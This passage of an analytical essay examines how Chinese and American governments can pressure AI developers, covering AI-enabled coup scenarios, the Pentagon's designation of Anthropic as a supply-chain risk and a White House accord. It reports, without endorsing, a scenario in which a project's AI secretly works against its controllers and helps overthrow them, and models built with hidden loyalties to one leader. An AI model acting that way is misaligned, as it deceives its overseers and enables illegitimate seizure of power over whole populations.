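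Even a successful takeover would give the Party control of only the people and the machines, not necessarily the AI. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the Party has complete control of the Chinese project, but the project's AI secretly works against it and helps to overthrow it. That part of the story is highly speculative, but arresting a founder would not remove the danger it describes.

Chinese readers heard little about this in the first days after AI 2027 was published. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined what news sites, forums and blogs published between 4 and 7 April 2025. Many reports left out China, DeepCent and the race with the United States, and others softened passages about espionage or AI that betrays its makers. Editors were probably avoiding a sensitive subject, so the omissions are not evidence of whether officials are making such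 plans.

### Reliance without an open break

A state can lose leverage over a company without a confrontation. If ministries, hospitals and the army build their work around one developer's model, punishing that developer would do the state more harm every year. At some point the harm exceeds the benefit, and officials start to give the company what it asks for. Outsiders would see only a trusted supplier with a great deal of influence.

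A state that holds a copy of the model is much safer. Grogan argues that governments should prefer models with published weights, because no supplier can withdraw the capability by changing its terms. Many Chinese local governments and hospitals installed DeepSeek's R1 soon after its release in 2025, and those that run it on their own machines could keep using it if the company disappeared. They would still want newer models, but they could get those from a competitor.

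This protection would end if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. The Party could then demand a private copy, but its own engineers would need to be good enough to run and repair it. A state that had let its engineers leave for private laboratories might own the weights and still depend on the company.

### Rulers can seize power with AI too

So far the danger has come from founders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, then at the research group Forethought, considers heads of state and military officials as well as the leaders of AI companies. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. The paper argues that if AI can do their jobs, a very small group could rule without them.

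"AI-Enabled Coups" lists three things that would make such a coup more likely. A government might deploy AI that obeys one leader rather than the law. Someone might build a hidden loyalty into a model during its development, and the model could then spread through the army and the civil service before anyone found the loyalty. A few people might also have sole access to AI that is far better than any other at weapons design, strategy or hacking.

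Davidson described three routes to power in an interview, *how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025).

| Route | Who could take it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Turning an existing army | A head of state, a general, or whoever controls the army's AI | Military machines that obey one person or hide a loyalty to him |
| Building a private force | Company leaders | Their own AI-controlled weapons and the factories to make them |
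| Removing checks from within office | An elected leader | AI that does the work of officials who might have objected |

Of the three routes, only the private force clearly puts a company against its government. A head of state could take either of the other two with help from an obedient developer.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write mainly about established democracies, where a coup would end elections. China has no national elections, but its leader still depends on other people. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters, and a military court later sent him to prison. Other commanders obeyed, so his refusal did not prevent the killings. But a leader who needs thousands of soldiers has to consider how many might refuse, and an army of machines would remove that constraint.

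With capable AI, a ruler would also no longer have to choose between able and loyal subordinates, a tradeoff Egorov and Sonin describe. The Politburo and the generals would lose much of their power to restrain him.

If the Party subordinates every AI developer, it moves concentrated power from founders to the Party's leaders rather than removing it. The Party's defenders can reply that this is still an improvement, because a ruling party has many members, rules for choosing leaders and some responsibility for a whole population, while a founder with a decisive capability would answer to nobody. This reply is stronger if the Party's senior members can still replace the leader, but AI that obeyed him alone would weaken that check.

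Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose independent searches for hidden loyalties in AI systems, access to the strongest systems shared among several institutions, and rules against using AI for coups. Each measure needs someone who can refuse the ruler. China's courts and auditors answer to the Party, so the Party would in effect be checking itself.

### The American counterparts of China's levers

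American officials have some of the same tools, but fewer that work on a company's everyday business.

| Lever | In China | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Licences for listed technologies, and a draft rule on weights | Licences for advanced chips and for large-scale computing sold to Chinese companies |
| Chips at home | The NDRC approves imports | No approval for ordinary domestic purchases |
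| Procurement | Police and ministries are major customers of some AI companies | Agencies can stop buying and make contractors remove a product |
| Emergency powers | Broad duties to help the police and intelligence services | The Defense Production Act of 1950 |
| Licensing | The CAC must register a public chatbot | No general federal licence |

Under the Defense Production Act, the US president can make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other orders. Joe Biden used the act in 2023 to make AI developers report their largest training runs, and Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025. Lawyers disagree about whether a president could use the act to make a company supply something it has chosen not to make, such as a model without its usual limits.

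Washington has also tried to control exports of AI model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required export licences for the strongest unpublished models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

US federal testing of new models before release is voluntary. The National Security Agency runs it under an executive order of June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). States can act separately, and on 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices.

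*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a system between state licensing and self-regulation, in which governments would set the required results and license private regulators, whose services AI companies would have to buy. Hadfield and Clark write that democracies have limited influence over industry, "a problem not faced by state-capitalist economies like China's". Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has an interest in how governments regulate AI. The contrast is fair about governments' power to punish companies but less so about their knowledge of them, because Chinese officials also struggle to learn what companies are doing.

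American developers answer to private investors and suppliers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later, after almost all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Liang could not lose his job this way, because he controls more than 99% of DeepSeek's votes. Grogan points out that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the cloud companies that finance them. Amazon, for example, had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. To defy everyone, an American founder would therefore need to escape private leverage as well as the government's.

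### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the negotiations failed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk and formally did so four days later, on 3 March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The label lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its contracts and order contractors to remove it from their military work.

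Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled against him on the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a military system. The court also found that he had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, and it permanently blocked the label under that law.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority did not require bad intentions. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted that officials could reasonably fear Claude would refuse during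 a battle, because it had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. The Pentagon had skipped required steps, but the majority considered this harmless error.

The Pentagon's best argument is that a government answerable to voters should decide how its army uses a lawful weapon, and that a supplier who can restrict that use has a kind of veto over military operations. Anthropic's is that any company may decide what it sells. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier without also ordering its contractors to drop Claude.

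On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers wrote that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the company and described the Pentagon's reasoning as "conclusion first and justification later". A think tank close to Trump backed the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own warnings about AI, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026).

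The government asked the full court on 18 November to refuse the rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the judges would probably grant the rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

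Anthropic has passed part of the test for a rival power centre. It defied the government on a matter officials cared about and criticised them in public, and the same people still run it. This was possible because judges could rule against the government and the Pentagon was only one of its many customers, protections that a Chinese company lacks. Its defiance was also limited, since it refused to sell something but did not try to stop the Pentagon from buying elsewhere.

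The Pentagon showed that it could replace Claude, but not quickly. It kept using the model after declaring it a risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 11 September, more than six months after the decision, officials expected to move all classified AI work to other companies by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Without a competitor that had a comparable model, the threat would have been much harder to carry out.

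Washington also still needs the technology. The 17 former officials cited the Pentagon's continuing interest in Claude Mythos, and by 1 December Anthropic had made Mythos 5.2 available to approved US public-sector cybersecurity teams through Amazon's government cloud.

OpenAI announced in July that its own Pentagon contracts have similar limits, which do not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon can accept such limits, and its quarrel with Anthropic may have had more to do with the exact wording, or with who decides when a limit applies. OpenAI added that companies should help inform these decisions but should not make them alone.

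The appeals court's interpretation could matter more to other companies than to Anthropic. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* expects that officials could use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a transport contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would also count as a risk. Suppliers that fear this will be more careful about setting limits, so punishing Anthropic also makes companies the government has not punished more obedient.

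### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what it calls super intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the promises in court. Trump called them "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee them.

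A Chinese ministry would normally issue rules with penalties instead of relying on voluntary promises. Still, a promise to a government that can blacklist suppliers is not entirely voluntary. Anthropic signed while the Pentagon was removing its models, perhaps out of conviction, to improve relations, or both. The accord's weakness is clearer for a company that would lose a lot by keeping a promise. The accord adds no written penalty to D, so only the company's reputation and the government's other powers would make it comply.

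The reported promises also cover the companies' conduct, not the government's use of AI, so they would do little about the danger from rulers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. American courts offer some protection against it. On 30 September Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on future weapons, and named Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, among its leaders. Three watchdog groups sued over its secrecy. On 23 November a federal judge called its work "entirely opaque" to the public and ordered officials to keep its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*. She had not yet decided whether the panel broke the law.
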